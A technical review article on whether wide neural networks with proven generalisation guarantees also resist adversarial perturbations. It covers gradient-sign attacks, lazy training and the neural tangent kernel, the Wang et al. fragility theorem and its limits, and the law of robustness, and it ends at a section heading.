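# Can over-parametrised neural networks with guaranteed generalisation also resist adversarial perturbations?

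## What is guaranteed, and what counts as a small perturbation

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training algorithm tunes until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. An over-parametrised network has more parameters than training examples. Classical statistics suggests that such a model should memorise its data and predict badly, but in practice these networks often predict well. Since about 2018, theorists have proved that some very wide ones can be trained efficiently and are then accurate on new data. Research since 2013 has also found that accurate networks are easy to fool with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to change the network's prediction. For an image classifier, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Whether networks with proven accuracy also resist such perturbations is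 a separate mathematical question, and the answer depends on what "accurate", "wide" and "small" mean.

### Adversarial examples and the one-step attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the shortest vector that, added to a correctly classified image, makes a network output a chosen wrong label. They found a short one for every image they tried. One of their small networks had a test error of 1.64% on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. MNIST pixels have a root-mean-square value of about 0.33, so the distortion is roughly 17% of a typical image's norm (its Euclidean length as a list of pixel values). For AlexNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs, the average distortion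 was 0.0065, a little over 1% of the norm of a photograph of medium brightness. Random noise was far less harmful, and half the digits were still classified correctly after adding noise with about three times the image's norm.

That search solves an optimisation problem for each image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single step, derived from a linear function w · x of d coordinates. Suppose every coordinate moves by c, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The output then rises by c times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This total grows with d, so in high dimension many tiny changes add up to a large one. For a network, the attacker computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves each pixel by c in the direction of the gradient's sign. With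 c = 0.25, this "fast gradient sign method" gave an error rate of 89.4% on a network trained on MNIST. The change is not small in Euclidean norm (about three quarters of a typical digit's norm), but people can still read the digits.

Training the same kind of network on random noise of the same size per pixel gave almost no protection. The attack still succeeded on 86.2% or 90.4% of images, depending on the noise. A random vector has an expected inner product of zero with any fixed direction, so it almost never lines up with the direction that most raises the loss. The attack takes little computation, which also made adversarial training practical. This method trains the network on inputs perturbed to raise the loss as much as possible.

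The theorems on wide networks mostly use a Euclidean version, which moves the input along the gradient itself instead of its sign. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as the "Fast Gradient L₂" method. For a network f with a single output, whose sign is the predicted label, the perturbation is η∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The attacker picks the sign and size of η to push the output through zero.

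Researchers disagree about how far linearity explains the success of this step. Common piecewise-linear networks divide their input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its one-step adversarial copy lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This rules out the explanation that the network is exactly linear over the whole step. The network could still be approximately linear, with a slope that changes at each boundary but not by much over the whole step, and this is enough for a proof that one step succeeds.

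### The network and its two kinds of error

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aₛ σ(wₛ · x), summed over s = 1, …, m

Each neuron s has a weight vector wₛ of length d, with one entry per input coordinate, and an output sign aₛ. The activation function is the ReLU, σ(z) = max{0, z}. At the start, every entry of wₛ is an independent standard normal draw, and every aₛ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the simplest version, training adjusts only the wₛ, so the m neurons have p = md trained parameters in total. Inputs have norm 1, and labels y are +1 or −1.

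The generalisation error is the probability that the trained classifier misclassifies a fresh example, P(y f(x) ≤ 0). The robust error is the probability that the classifier misclassifies a fresh example or some point within an allowed distance R of it. The robust error is therefore at least as large as the generalisation error. Its definition assumes that every point within R of an example has the same label as the example, which makes sense only if R is too small to change the true class.

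*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies regression, where the target is a number. It defines adversarial risk as the expected squared difference between the true value at an input x and the worst prediction within the allowed distance of x.

### Why a wide network barely has to move

For an input x of norm 1, each wₛ · x has a standard normal distribution at initialisation. The m terms in the sum therefore have size about 1 and random signs, so they largely cancel and their total is of order √m. The factor 1/√m makes the output of order 1 at any width.

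Training replaces random signs with coordinated ones. Suppose every neuron moves a distance C/√m in the direction that helps on a given input. Each neuron's term changes by up to C/√m, which the factor of 1/√m in front reduces to C/m. About half of the m neurons are switched on for that input, and their contributions add up, so the output changes by about C/2. So the wider the network, the less each neuron has to move to change the output by a fixed amount. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) defines the lazy regime as the set of networks in which every neuron lies within C/√m of its starting weights, for some constant C.

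Because each weight vector moves so little, the output is also nearly linear in the weights. The derivative of the output with respect to wₛ is (1/√m) aₛ x when the neuron is on and zero when it is off. This derivative depends on the current weights only through the on/off state, so the output is exactly linear in the weights as long as no neuron switches. A neuron can switch only if wₛ · x started within C/√m of zero, which is rare for a standard normal number. Wang and colleagues show that, for a given input, the number of neurons that switch is at most a multiple of √m, out of m. Each of these contributes a term no larger than C/√m before the 1/√m scaling, so together they change the output by at most about C²/√m from its linear approximation. With C = 10, d = 784 and a million neurons, each weight vector has length about 28 and moves by at most 0.01, roughly 1% of the neurons can switch,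 and the departure from linearity is at most about 0.1, against an output of order 1. With ten thousand neurons the bound would be 1, which is too weak to be useful.

The linear function that the network follows has fixed features, one for each weight, namely the derivatives of the output at the start. The inner product of these features for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the similarity measure that governs a very wide network trained in the lazy regime. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018. For the network above at infinite width it has a closed form,

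K(x, x′) = (x · x′) · (π − θ)/(2π)

where θ is the angle between the two inputs and the second factor is the chance that a random neuron is on for both. The network is linear in its weights but not in its inputs, since the features themselves depend on x through the on/off states. Lazy training therefore does not reduce the network to the simple function w · x for which Goodfellow and colleagues made their argument, and its fragility or robustness needs its own proof.

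Networks can also enter this regime without being wide. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that almost any differentiable model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move a distance of order 1/α, and the scaled model stays within order 1/α of its linear approximation. In the two-layer network, the factor 1/√m has this effect as m grows. With a factor of 1/m, the neurons keep moving appreciably however many there are, which allows the feature-learning regime, in which hidden weights move far enough to change what the neurons respond to. Chizat and colleagues make the initial output zero by pairing neurons that have the same starting wₛ and opposite signs aₛ. Several proofs use this zero-output start because it removes the random function that the untrained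 network would otherwise add to the trained one.

They also measured how lazy training affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a widened ResNet image network reached 91.0% test accuracy with ordinary training and 56.7% when they forced it into the lazy regime. Part of the gap came from poor numerical conditioning, and they cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%.

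### What a guarantee contains

The lazy regime is attractive because it makes proofs possible. The usual training losses are convex functions of the output. If the output is nearly linear in the weights, the loss is nearly convex in the weights too, and gradient descent (repeated small steps that lower the loss) cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. Because the weights move so little, the test error can also be bounded. A network whose neurons must all stay within C/√m of a fixed start can compute too limited a range of functions to fit arbitrary labels on a large sample. When such a network does fit its sample well, the fit is unlikely to be due to chance, and it carries over to new data.

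*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proves one of the sharpest results of this kind. It assumes a margin γ > 0, which means that some rule assigns a direction of length at most 1 to every possible starting weight vector of a neuron. If every neuron moves in its assigned direction, the output must move towards the correct label by at least γ per unit of movement, for almost every example the data source can produce. If a flat boundary separates the two classes with margin γ₀, the assumption holds with γ = γ₀/2.

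Now fix a target ε and a failure probability q, and set

λ = (4/γ) · (√(2 ln(4n/q)) + ln(4/ε))

Suppose the width m is at least 4096λ²/γ⁶ and the step size η is at most 1. Then within about 2λ²/(ηε) steps gradient descent reaches a network with training loss at most ε, no neuron having moved further than 4λ/(γ√m). With probability at least 1 − 4q, the generalisation error of that network is at most

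2ε + 4λ/(γ√n) + 6√(ln(2/q)/(2n))

The middle term is the bound on each neuron's movement with n in place of m, so the test guarantee depends directly on the weights moving little. The required width is polylogarithmic, meaning that it grows only with powers of the logarithms of n, 1/ε and 1/q. Earlier proofs needed widths polynomial in at least one of these quantities; one that Ji and Telgarsky cite needed on the order of n⁶ neurons.

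The constants in the theorem are large. For inputs of norm 1, the margin cannot exceed 1/2. Even at that value, with ε and q both 0.01 and ten thousand examples, the formula requires about two billion neurons, and the middle term is about 7, which is useless as a bound on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes around 70 million examples. The theorem is best read as a statement about how width and sample size must grow, not as a certificate for a particular network.

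The margin assumption also excludes label noise, because an input that sometimes carries one label and sometimes the other cannot have a positive margin for both. Ji and Telgarsky prove that when the true labels of n training examples are replaced with coin flips, the kernel's margin usually falls to 1/√(20n) or less, and the theorem then requires a width polynomial in n.

The guarantee applies only to examples drawn from the same source as the training data, not to perturbed inputs. An adversary picks a point after training, and the source may produce such points with probability zero. The margin does not help, because it measures distance between the kernel's features rather than between inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to virtually every test image. If so, a generalisation error near 0 can coexist with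 a robust error near 1, and Wang and colleagues prove that this happens in the lazy regime. There are fewer theoretical results showing robustness. Hou and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the robustness of NTK models that overfit under standard training was still largely unexplored.

### Sensitivity, Lipschitz constants and interpolation

A robust error is hard to compute, so many theorems bound a gradient instead. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, define the sensitivity of a network at an input x as

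S(x) = ‖x‖ · ‖∇f(x)‖

the input's norm times the norm of the output's gradient with respect to the input. If an attacker moves x by a fraction t of its norm in the worst direction, the output changes by about t · S(x), so the prediction flips at a fraction of roughly |f(x)|/S(x). With an output of size 1, a sensitivity of 5 means that the attacker needs about 20% of the norm, and a sensitivity of 28 means about 3.6%. Bombari and colleagues accordingly count a model as robust when its sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows, and as vulnerable when the sensitivity grows with, say, the number of pixels. The estimate is a first-order one. It is reliable while the gradient stays roughly constant along the step, and a proof that a prediction really flips has to establish that separately.

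The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input, over all pairs of inputs. It is a stricter measure because one steep spot raises it, even far from any real data. If the constant is L and the output at x is f(x), no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/L can flip the prediction, so a smaller L guarantees resistance to larger perturbations. A large value is only weak evidence that small perturbations can flip predictions, particularly when it is an upper bound on the constant. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the constant of each of AlexNet's eight layers separately. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, which is compatible with adversarial examples but does not imply them.

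The "law of robustness" that Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), reviewing their proof, treats a constant near 1 as the sign of a robust model, which assumes that inputs have norm 1. Other papers scale their inputs to norm √d, which is natural for images whose pixel values stay in a fixed range. The same network then has a Lipschitz constant smaller by a factor of √d, but its sensitivity is unchanged because the larger norm and the smaller gradient cancel.

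Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including its noise. If the output is linear in the weights and there are enough parameters to fit any set of labels, many weight settings interpolate, and gradient descent on the squared error converges to the one nearest its starting point. This gives an explicit formula for the trained function, from which Bombari and colleagues compute its sensitivity. Interpolation and laziness are separate conditions. Ji and Telgarsky's network is lazy but stops training at a small positive loss, and a network whose neurons' weights move far from their starting values can also interpolate. Overfitting is called benign when a network interpolates noisy data and still has low error on new data, but this error is again measured only on unperturbed inputs.

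### Two scales of "small"

Theorems about adversarial perturbations measure size in one of two ways, and results at different scales can seem to contradict each other.

Some papers allow a change of order 1/√d as a fraction of the input's norm, where d is the number of values in the input. This fraction shrinks as images gain pixels. It is 3.6% for an MNIST image (d = 784), 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and about 0.26% for a colour photograph at 224 × 224 pixels. Other papers allow a constant fraction, say 5%, whatever the dimension. Bombari and colleagues defend the constant fraction by arguing that changing every pixel by a given amount is the same kind of disturbance in a small image as in a large one. The fast gradient sign method with a fixed step per pixel also makes changes on this scale.

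The scale 1/√d recurs because a random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so a step along it changes the output by only about 1/√d as much as an equal step along the gradient. Random noise at a constant fraction of the norm therefore has an effect of the same order as a gradient step at a fraction 1/√d. A network that tolerates ordinary noise but fails under gradient steps at a fraction 1/√d has a sensitivity of order √d, while the sensitivity of one that withstands gradient steps at a constant fraction does not grow with d.

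Smaller perturbations give the attacker fewer options, so a proof of fragility is stronger at the 1/√d scale and a proof of robustness is stronger at the constant scale. A network can be safe against perturbations well below 1/√d of the norm and still fail at 5%. The phrase "of order 1/√d" also allows for a constant factor, which matters a good deal at realistic dimensions. A factor of 5 raises the 3.6% for MNIST to 18%, about the size of the distortions that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013.

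## The case that networks trained near their starting weights are always fragile

A random function of a high-dimensional input is easy to fool. Its output at a typical input is of order 1, but its gradient has length of order √d, so a gradient step of about 1/√d of the input's norm changes the sign. Between 2020 and 2022, a series of papers proved this for untrained networks and then for every network in the lazy regime, whatever the data or the training algorithm. The lazy-regime theorem is a direct negative answer to whether wide, accurate networks are also robust. Its main weakness is that the fragility it proves comes from the random initial weights and so exists before training.

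### A random linear function

Let f(x) = w · x, where the d entries of w are independent standard normal draws and x has norm 1. The output is a standard normal number, so its size is about 1 in any dimension. The gradient with respect to x is w, whose length is about √d. A step of length 1/√d against the gradient therefore lowers the output by about 1, which is enough to take an output of 1 to zero. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this step is about 3.6% of the image's norm.

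The output is small because w and x point in unrelated directions. The length of the step, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient, which is of order 1/√d for two unrelated directions in d dimensions. The same formula holds for any ReLU network without bias terms, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so f(x) = ∇f(x) · x. To first order, then, the network resists gradient steps only to the extent that its gradient lies along the input.

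A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the step always succeeds. A network's gradient changes whenever a neuron switches on or off, and most of the work in the proofs is showing that this change is small over so short a step.

### Untrained networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, gave what they believed to be the first proof of this kind for Euclidean perturbations. They studied ReLU networks with random normal weights and a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any non-zero input, with probability tending to 1 as the input dimension d grows, following the gradient for a distance of about 1/√d times the input's norm (up to logarithmic factors) flips the output's sign. The proof uses gradient flow, which updates the direction continuously and so corresponds to an attack with many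 tiny steps.

The proof depends on the layers narrowing. The gradient at an input is the product of the weight matrices, with the columns for switched-off neurons set to zero. If a layer is much narrower than the one before it, its random matrix still spans every output direction after losing a large share of its columns. The product therefore cannot get close to zero anywhere near the input, and because the gradient stays large, a small change to the input can bring the output to zero.

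Earlier theorems had shown that for some spread-out data, such as points uniform on a sphere, every classifier that divides the data into sizeable classes has adversarial examples. Daniely and Schacham's result instead attributes them to the network, because it holds for every input distribution, including those that some other classifier handles robustly. They consider these distributions the interesting cases, because people recognise images that fool networks. They also trained networks of 2 to 8 layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to classify MNIST digits as even or odd. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example by changing the image by at most a few times 1/√d of its norm. The theorem doesn't cover trained weights or hidden layers of equal width, so the 1/√d scale seems to hold more widely than the theorem proves.

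Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied over-parametrised networks, which have many neurons, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their theorem covers random two-layer ReLU networks with widths from about d(log d)² to about exp(d^0.24), and it replaces the gradient flow with a single gradient step. The network's output may vary in complicated ways over distances comparable to the input's norm, but over much shorter distances the gradient hardly changes, so the linear argument applies. Bubeck and colleagues present this as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity hypothesis. They left open a narrow band of widths near d, and also widths exponential in d, where the network approaches a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal).

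For ReLU neurons, Bubeck and colleagues note that the attacker can step along one fixed direction, the sum of all the vectors aₛwₛ, without computing the gradient at the particular input. The ReLU can be written as σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, so the random network is the sum of a linear function of the input and a term made of absolute values. The gradient of the linear part is the fixed sum divided by 2√m, and its length is about √d/2. Other researchers had already found such "universal" perturbations for image classifiers in practice.

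*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the two-layer result to general activation functions. It showed that there is a successful one-step perturbation whose size, relative to the input's norm, tends to zero as d and m grow. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers get narrower. They proved that one gradient step of order 1/√d of the input's norm flips the sign of a random network's output at any fixed depth, if the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The constant in front of 1/√d grows exponentially with depth. The theorem also needs some limit on depth, because a random network whose depth grows like a power of d computes a nearly constant function, so a small perturbation doesn't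 change its sign.

None of these theorems covers a trained network. Bartlett and colleagues ended their introduction by asking whether networks trained from random weights stay nearly linear, and so stay fragile for the same reason.

### The theorem for every lazy network

Wang and colleagues answered that question at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 for two-layer networks in the lazy regime. For their Theorem 3.1, fix an input x, a movement constant C and a failure probability q, and suppose that the width satisfies

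max{d^2.4, c₁ log(1/q)} ≤ m ≤ c₂ exp(d^0.24)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on m or d. Then with probability at least 1 − q over the random start, the following holds for all networks whose neurons lie within C/√m of their starting weights. A single step η∇f(x), with η of size c₃/‖∇f(x)‖² and the appropriate sign, flips the sign of the output. The length of the step is c₃/‖∇f(x)‖, which is of order 1/√d.

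Once the random draw is made, the theorem covers every setting of the weights inside the ball at once, so it applies whichever labels the network learned, whichever loss it minimised and whether or not the training was adversarial. It therefore conflicts with an assumption in Gao and colleagues' 2019 analysis of adversarial training. Multiplying all the hidden weights by a positive number does not change the sign of the output, so any network that can be rescaled into the ball this way is equally fragile, even if it starts outside the ball.

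Corollary 3.2 turns this statement about one input into a statement about robust error. For any data distribution on the unit sphere and a perturbation size R of order 1/√d (up to logarithmic factors), with probability at least 1 − 10q every network in the ball has a robust error of at least 0.9. The derivation is short. At each input, the chance that some network in the ball resists the attack is at most q. On average over random starts, then, at most a share q of the data consists of inputs where any network resists. By Markov's inequality, that share exceeds one tenth with probability at most 10q. Everywhere else, the network either misclassifies the input already or does so after the step. (The printed proof takes a supremum over networks where it needs an infimum, but the theorem covers all of them at once, so the conclusion stands.)

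The corollary applies regardless of how hard the task is, even when the data consist of two opposite points on the sphere with different labels, which a linear classifier separates as robustly as possible.

### The three bounds in the proof

Suppose that f(x) is positive and the attacker takes a step of length L against the gradient. Let D be the largest change in the gradient anywhere within L of x. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives

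f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) − L · (‖∇f(x)‖ − D)

If D is at most half of ‖∇f(x)‖, a step slightly longer than 2f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ makes the output negative. The proof must therefore show that, for every network in the ball, the output is of order 1, the gradient is of order √d and D is well below √d.

The output is easy to bound. At the starting weights its size is at most about √(2 ln(2/q)) with high probability, and moving within the ball changes it by at most C. For a wide enough network, the output therefore stays below 2√(ln(2/q)) + C. This step also determines the radius of the ball, because a larger radius would let the output grow with the width.

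Wang and colleagues remove the gradient's component along x and bound what remains. Before training, whether a neuron is on or off depends only on wₛ · x, which is independent of the part of wₛ perpendicular to x. The perpendicular gradient is therefore a normal random vector. Since about half the neurons are on, each coordinate has variance of about 1/2 and the vector's length is about √(d/2). Training can shorten this vector by moving the weights, which takes away at most C, and by switching neurons on or off, which changes the sum. The proof therefore has to count the neurons that switch.

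Only a neuron whose wₛ · x started within C/√m of zero can switch, and on average there are fewer than C√m of these. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count of independent events strays from its average, the actual number exceeds the average by at most √(m ln(1/q)/2) with probability at least 1 − q. With C = 10, a hundred thousand neurons and q = 0.01, the total is at most about 3,600, or 3.6% of the network. Wang and colleagues bound the effect of these neurons on the gradient by roughly √d times the square root of their share of the network. That share shrinks as m grows, so the effect becomes negligible compared with √d. They conclude that ‖∇f(x)‖ is at least √d/4 for every network in the ball, once d and m are large enough.

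The hardest part of the proof is bounding how much the gradient changes along the step. For one fixed perturbation of size R, a neuron of the untrained network switches with probability at most R√(2 ln d) + 1/d, which is about 13% at d = 784 and R = 1/28. The switching neurons have random output signs, so their contributions largely cancel in any fixed direction. But the attacker computes the perturbation from the weights, so the cancellation must hold for all perturbations and directions simultaneously. The proof uses a fine grid over both, with exponentially many points in d, and shows that the bound holds at every grid point and changes little between them.

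Both limits on the width come from this argument. A wider network needs a finer grid, which adds a factor containing log m, and this factor is small enough for the proof to work only while m is below about exp(d^0.24). More neurons can switch between neighbouring grid points, and the proof can bound their number by a multiple of √m only if √m exceeds about d log(md)/3. The lower limit, m ≥ d^2.4, ensures this. The upper limit comes from the method of proof, and the theorem does not imply that wider networks become robust.

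### Experiments on the digits 0 and 1

Wang and colleagues tested the predicted scales on the MNIST images of 0 and 1, with 12,665 training and 2,115 test examples. They reduced the resolution to get input dimensions d from 25 to 784, and used widths m of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They first trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, stopping if any neuron moved further than C/√m from its start, with C between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%. They then searched for the smallest gradient step that changed each prediction. The length of the gradient grew roughly like √d, and the perturbation, as a fraction of the input's norm, shrank roughly like 1/√d. Larger values of C required larger perturbations.

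A second set of runs used adversarial training, and any neuron that had left the ball was moved back to its edge after each update. The attack was projected gradient descent, which takes many gradient steps and keeps the perturbed image within the allowed distance. With 1,000 neurons and C = 10, the networks withstood perturbations below about 5/√d of the image's norm, but just above that size their accuracy fell to zero. At full resolution the threshold is 18%, which a person can easily see.

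Wang and colleagues then fixed d at 784 and the perturbation at 20% of the norm, and varied the width and the allowed movement. Robust accuracy was zero when the neurons had to stay well within 25/√m of their starting weights. Once they could move slightly further than 25/√m, adversarial training produced networks that withstood the attack completely. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. The size of the gain is hard to judge because networks with 1,000 neurons and C = 10 had already withstood perturbations of almost 18%, and the later runs show only that a larger C is enough for 20%.

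The narrowest networks were also not very lazy. With 1,000 neurons and C = 10, each neuron may move by up to 0.32, and about a quarter of them start close enough to zero on a given input to switch on or off. With C = 25, more than half do. The output of such a network need not be close to linear in its weights, even though it meets the formal definition of the lazy regime. At a width of 100,000, the shares are about 2.5% and 6%, so those networks are a fairer test of the theory.

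### How far the theorem reaches

Wang and colleagues leave the constants in their theorem unspecified, but if all of them are set to 1, no width satisfies the theorem's condition for images of ordinary benchmark size. At d = 784, the width would have to be above d^2.4, which is 8.8 million neurons, and below exp(d^0.24), which is 141. A width can satisfy both limits only once d reaches about 3 million, roughly the number of values in a one-megapixel colour photograph, and that width is about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons.

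The constants in the proof are even less favourable. With a width of d^2.4 and a step of 1/√d, the bound on the change in the gradient falls below the bound on the gradient only when d exceeds roughly 10²³. Researchers seldom try to optimise the constants in proofs of this kind, and the experiments found the 1/√d scale in networks far outside the proven range. The theorem describes a limit in which d and m grow together, so the evidence for any actual network is experimental.

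A more serious concern is that the theorem keeps the movement constant C fixed while d grows, although the size of the successful perturbation depends on C. The following rough estimate of this dependence is not in the paper. Training within the ball can raise the output at a given input by about C/2 by adding a component of length C/2 along the input to the gradient. The random part of the gradient, of length √(d/2), stays perpendicular to the input, so the cosine between input and gradient is at most about C/√(2d). For C = 10 and d = 784, this gives 25% of the input's norm, the same order as the 18% that adversarial training reached. The factor of 5 in the observed threshold 5/√d therefore probably reflects the choice of C = 10.

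If C could grow in proportion to √d, this estimate would become a constant fraction of the norm, and the proof would fail as well. The bound on the gradient subtracts C from a starting length of √(d/2), which is about 20 at d = 784. The observed threshold for recovery, C = 25, exceeds that length and is close to √784 = 28. Wang and colleagues measured the threshold only at d = 784, so their experiment cannot distinguish a threshold fixed at 25 from one that grows like 0.9√d.

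Half of the untrained network is a linear function whose gradient has length √d/2. Training can cancel this function by shifting every neuron a distance C/√m in the direction opposite to the gradient, which changes the slope by C/2. The cancellation is complete at every input at once when C = √d, which may explain why robustness returned at about that value in the experiment. On this reading, the networks failed because training could not remove a linear function that had nothing to do with the digits.

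### The starting function as the source of the fragility

The main objection to the theorem follows from the same observation. A lazy network computes its starting function plus a learned correction. In the proof, the gradient of order √d comes entirely from the starting function, and the correction is considered only because it might reduce that gradient. With a zero-output start, mirrored pairs of neurons cancel, so the starting function and its gradient are zero everywhere. The theorem does not apply to such a start because it assumes that all the neurons are independent.

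A small construction, which Wang and colleagues do not discuss, shows how much changes. Suppose that a flat boundary with unit normal u separates the two classes with margin γ₀. Take a zero-output start, and in each pair move the positive neuron from w to w + cu and the negative neuron from w to w − cu, where c = C/√m. Up to the factor 1/√m, the pair then contributes

σ(w · x + c u · x) − σ(w · x − c u · x)

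The ReLU never decreases, so this difference is either zero or has the same sign as u · x. The contributions from different pairs therefore never cancel, and the network predicts the sign of u · x wherever at least one neuron is on. No perturbation shorter than γ₀ can move an example across the boundary, so the robust error is zero for every R below γ₀. The neurons have moved by exactly C/√m, which puts the network in the lazy regime by Wang and colleagues' measure of movement. The corollary rules out any such network when the starting weights are independent, but one always exists for data of this kind when the weights start in mirrored pairs.

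Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, analysed the two parts of a lazy network separately in an idealised regression problem. The inputs are normally distributed, the target is a quadratic function, the neurons square their inputs, the width is proportional to the input dimension d, and the data are unlimited and noise-free. They measure fragility by the average squared length of the model's gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target. A value of 1 means the model is as sensitive as the target.

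Their Theorem 6.1 drops the starting function from the formula and keeps only the learned correction. Write r for m/d or 1, whichever is smaller, and β for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the target and equals 1 when the target treats all directions alike. The relative sensitivity of the trained model tends to

(r + r²)/2 + β(r − r²)/2

which never exceeds 1. Lazy training without the random start therefore gives a model at least as robust as the target. For β = 1 the formula reduces to r, while the relative test error is 1 − r, so the two always add up to 1.

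Dohmatob and Bietti find the same sum for fully trained networks and for very wide random features models, in which the first layer stays random and only the second is trained. They describe it as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The trade-off is mild, since the least accurate model on this scale is insensitive only because it outputs zero everywhere, and an accurate model is only as sensitive as the target.

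Under Theorem 6.2, adding the starting function back leaves the test error unchanged but raises the sensitivity by exactly the amount that the untrained network had. In simulations with d = 450 and widths from 10 to 1,500, the extra sensitivity appeared when the starting function was large relative to the target. Dohmatob and Bietti therefore attribute the extra sensitivity to badly scaled starting weights, and ask how large those weights should be.

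The two halves of Theorem 6.2 conflict, however, once the width reaches d. The test error is then zero in the limit. Every function in this setting is quadratic, and when the mean squared difference between two quadratic functions of normally distributed inputs vanishes, so does the difference between their gradients. A model with no test error must therefore have the same sensitivity as the target, with none left over from initialisation. With unlimited data and enough neurons, training would erase the network's random initial function. That function can survive when there are too few examples to determine the learned function in every direction, or when the neurons are not allowed to move far enough to cancel it. Wang and colleagues' theorem restricts the neurons' movement in this way. Dohmatob and Bietti's work is good evidence that the learned correction need not be fragile, but weaker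 evidence about how much fragility a real network inherits from its starting weights.

### Accuracy without robustness

The objection does not refute the theorem. Ji and Telgarsky's guarantee of accuracy, like most results of its kind, concerns networks that start from independent random weights, and Wang and colleagues prove that those networks are fragile. The two theorems can be combined because they use the same network and the same starting weights. If a flat boundary separates the data with margin γ₀, and the number of examples and the target accuracy are fixed, then Ji and Telgarsky's bound on how far each neuron moves has the form C/√m, where C does not depend on d. As d grows, with the width inside the permitted range, the trained network has a small generalisation error by their theorem and a robust error of at least 0.9 by Corollary 3.2. A robust classifier still exists for this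 data, since no perturbation shorter than γ₀ changes the true class.

A proof that a wide network generalises therefore does not show that it resists perturbations, even on data where resistance is possible. The network remains fragile whatever the labels, loss or optimiser, as long as the starting weights are independent and the neurons stay within C/√m of them. But this result, again, matters only in very high dimensions. With the 70 million examples required for Ji and Telgarsky's bound to be informative, C is about 840, and the estimate C/√(2d) falls below 5% of the norm only when d exceeds 140 million.

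The theorem does not show that lazy training is fragile for all starting weights. The construction with mirrored pairs gives a robust network inside the ball, but a proof that lazy training can be robust must also show that training finds such a network. Bombari and colleagues proved in 2023 that training does reach robust NTK models when the network's initial output is zero, under certain conditions on the activation function and the number of parameters.

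## The case that more parameters bring robustness

In repeated experiments, larger networks have resisted perturbations better than small ones, and one line of theory explains this by counting parameters. According to the "law of robustness", a model needs only about n parameters to fit n noisy labels, but about nd to fit them with a smooth function, where d is the input dimension. A network can then have many more parameters than examples and still be hundreds of times too small to be robust. But the law gives only a lower bound, so it does not guarantee that a network with nd parameters will be robust. Later theorems show that one kind of model becomes insensitive to perturbations at about that size, while another stays fragile however large it is.

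### One neuron per example

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) stated the law as a conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They considered two-layer networks that fit n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each with a random binary label. About n/d neurons are enough to fit the data, because each neuron has d weights, which gives about n parameters in total. They conjectured that any network with m neurons that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed multiple of √(n/m). This lower bound is of order √d at the minimum width of n/d. Under the conjecture, keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as n and d grow takes about n neurons, which is d times the minimum.

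That number is also sufficient. Random points in high dimension are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the caps around them, each made up of the points x with xᵢ · x ≥ 0.9, do not overlap. Consider the network

f(x) = Σ 10 yᵢ σ(xᵢ · x − 0.9), summed over i = 1, …, n

Neuron i is zero outside the i-th cap and contributes exactly yᵢ at its centre, and the slope never exceeds 10. A second conjecture is that, with a suitable activation function, networks can achieve a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/m) at every width m between n/d and n.

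Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved parts of both conjectures. They proved the lower bound when n is about d, and also for polynomial activations of degree q when n is about d^q. For general n, they proved it only for the product of the norms of the two weight layers, which is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. They also trained ReLU networks to memorise random labels and recorded the largest gradient at 1,000 random points. With 10,000 examples and d between 10 and 5,000, this gradient stayed roughly constant when m = n and grew in proportion to √d when m = 10n/d. Both results agree with the conjectures, although random sampling can miss the points where the gradient is largest.

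### The universal law

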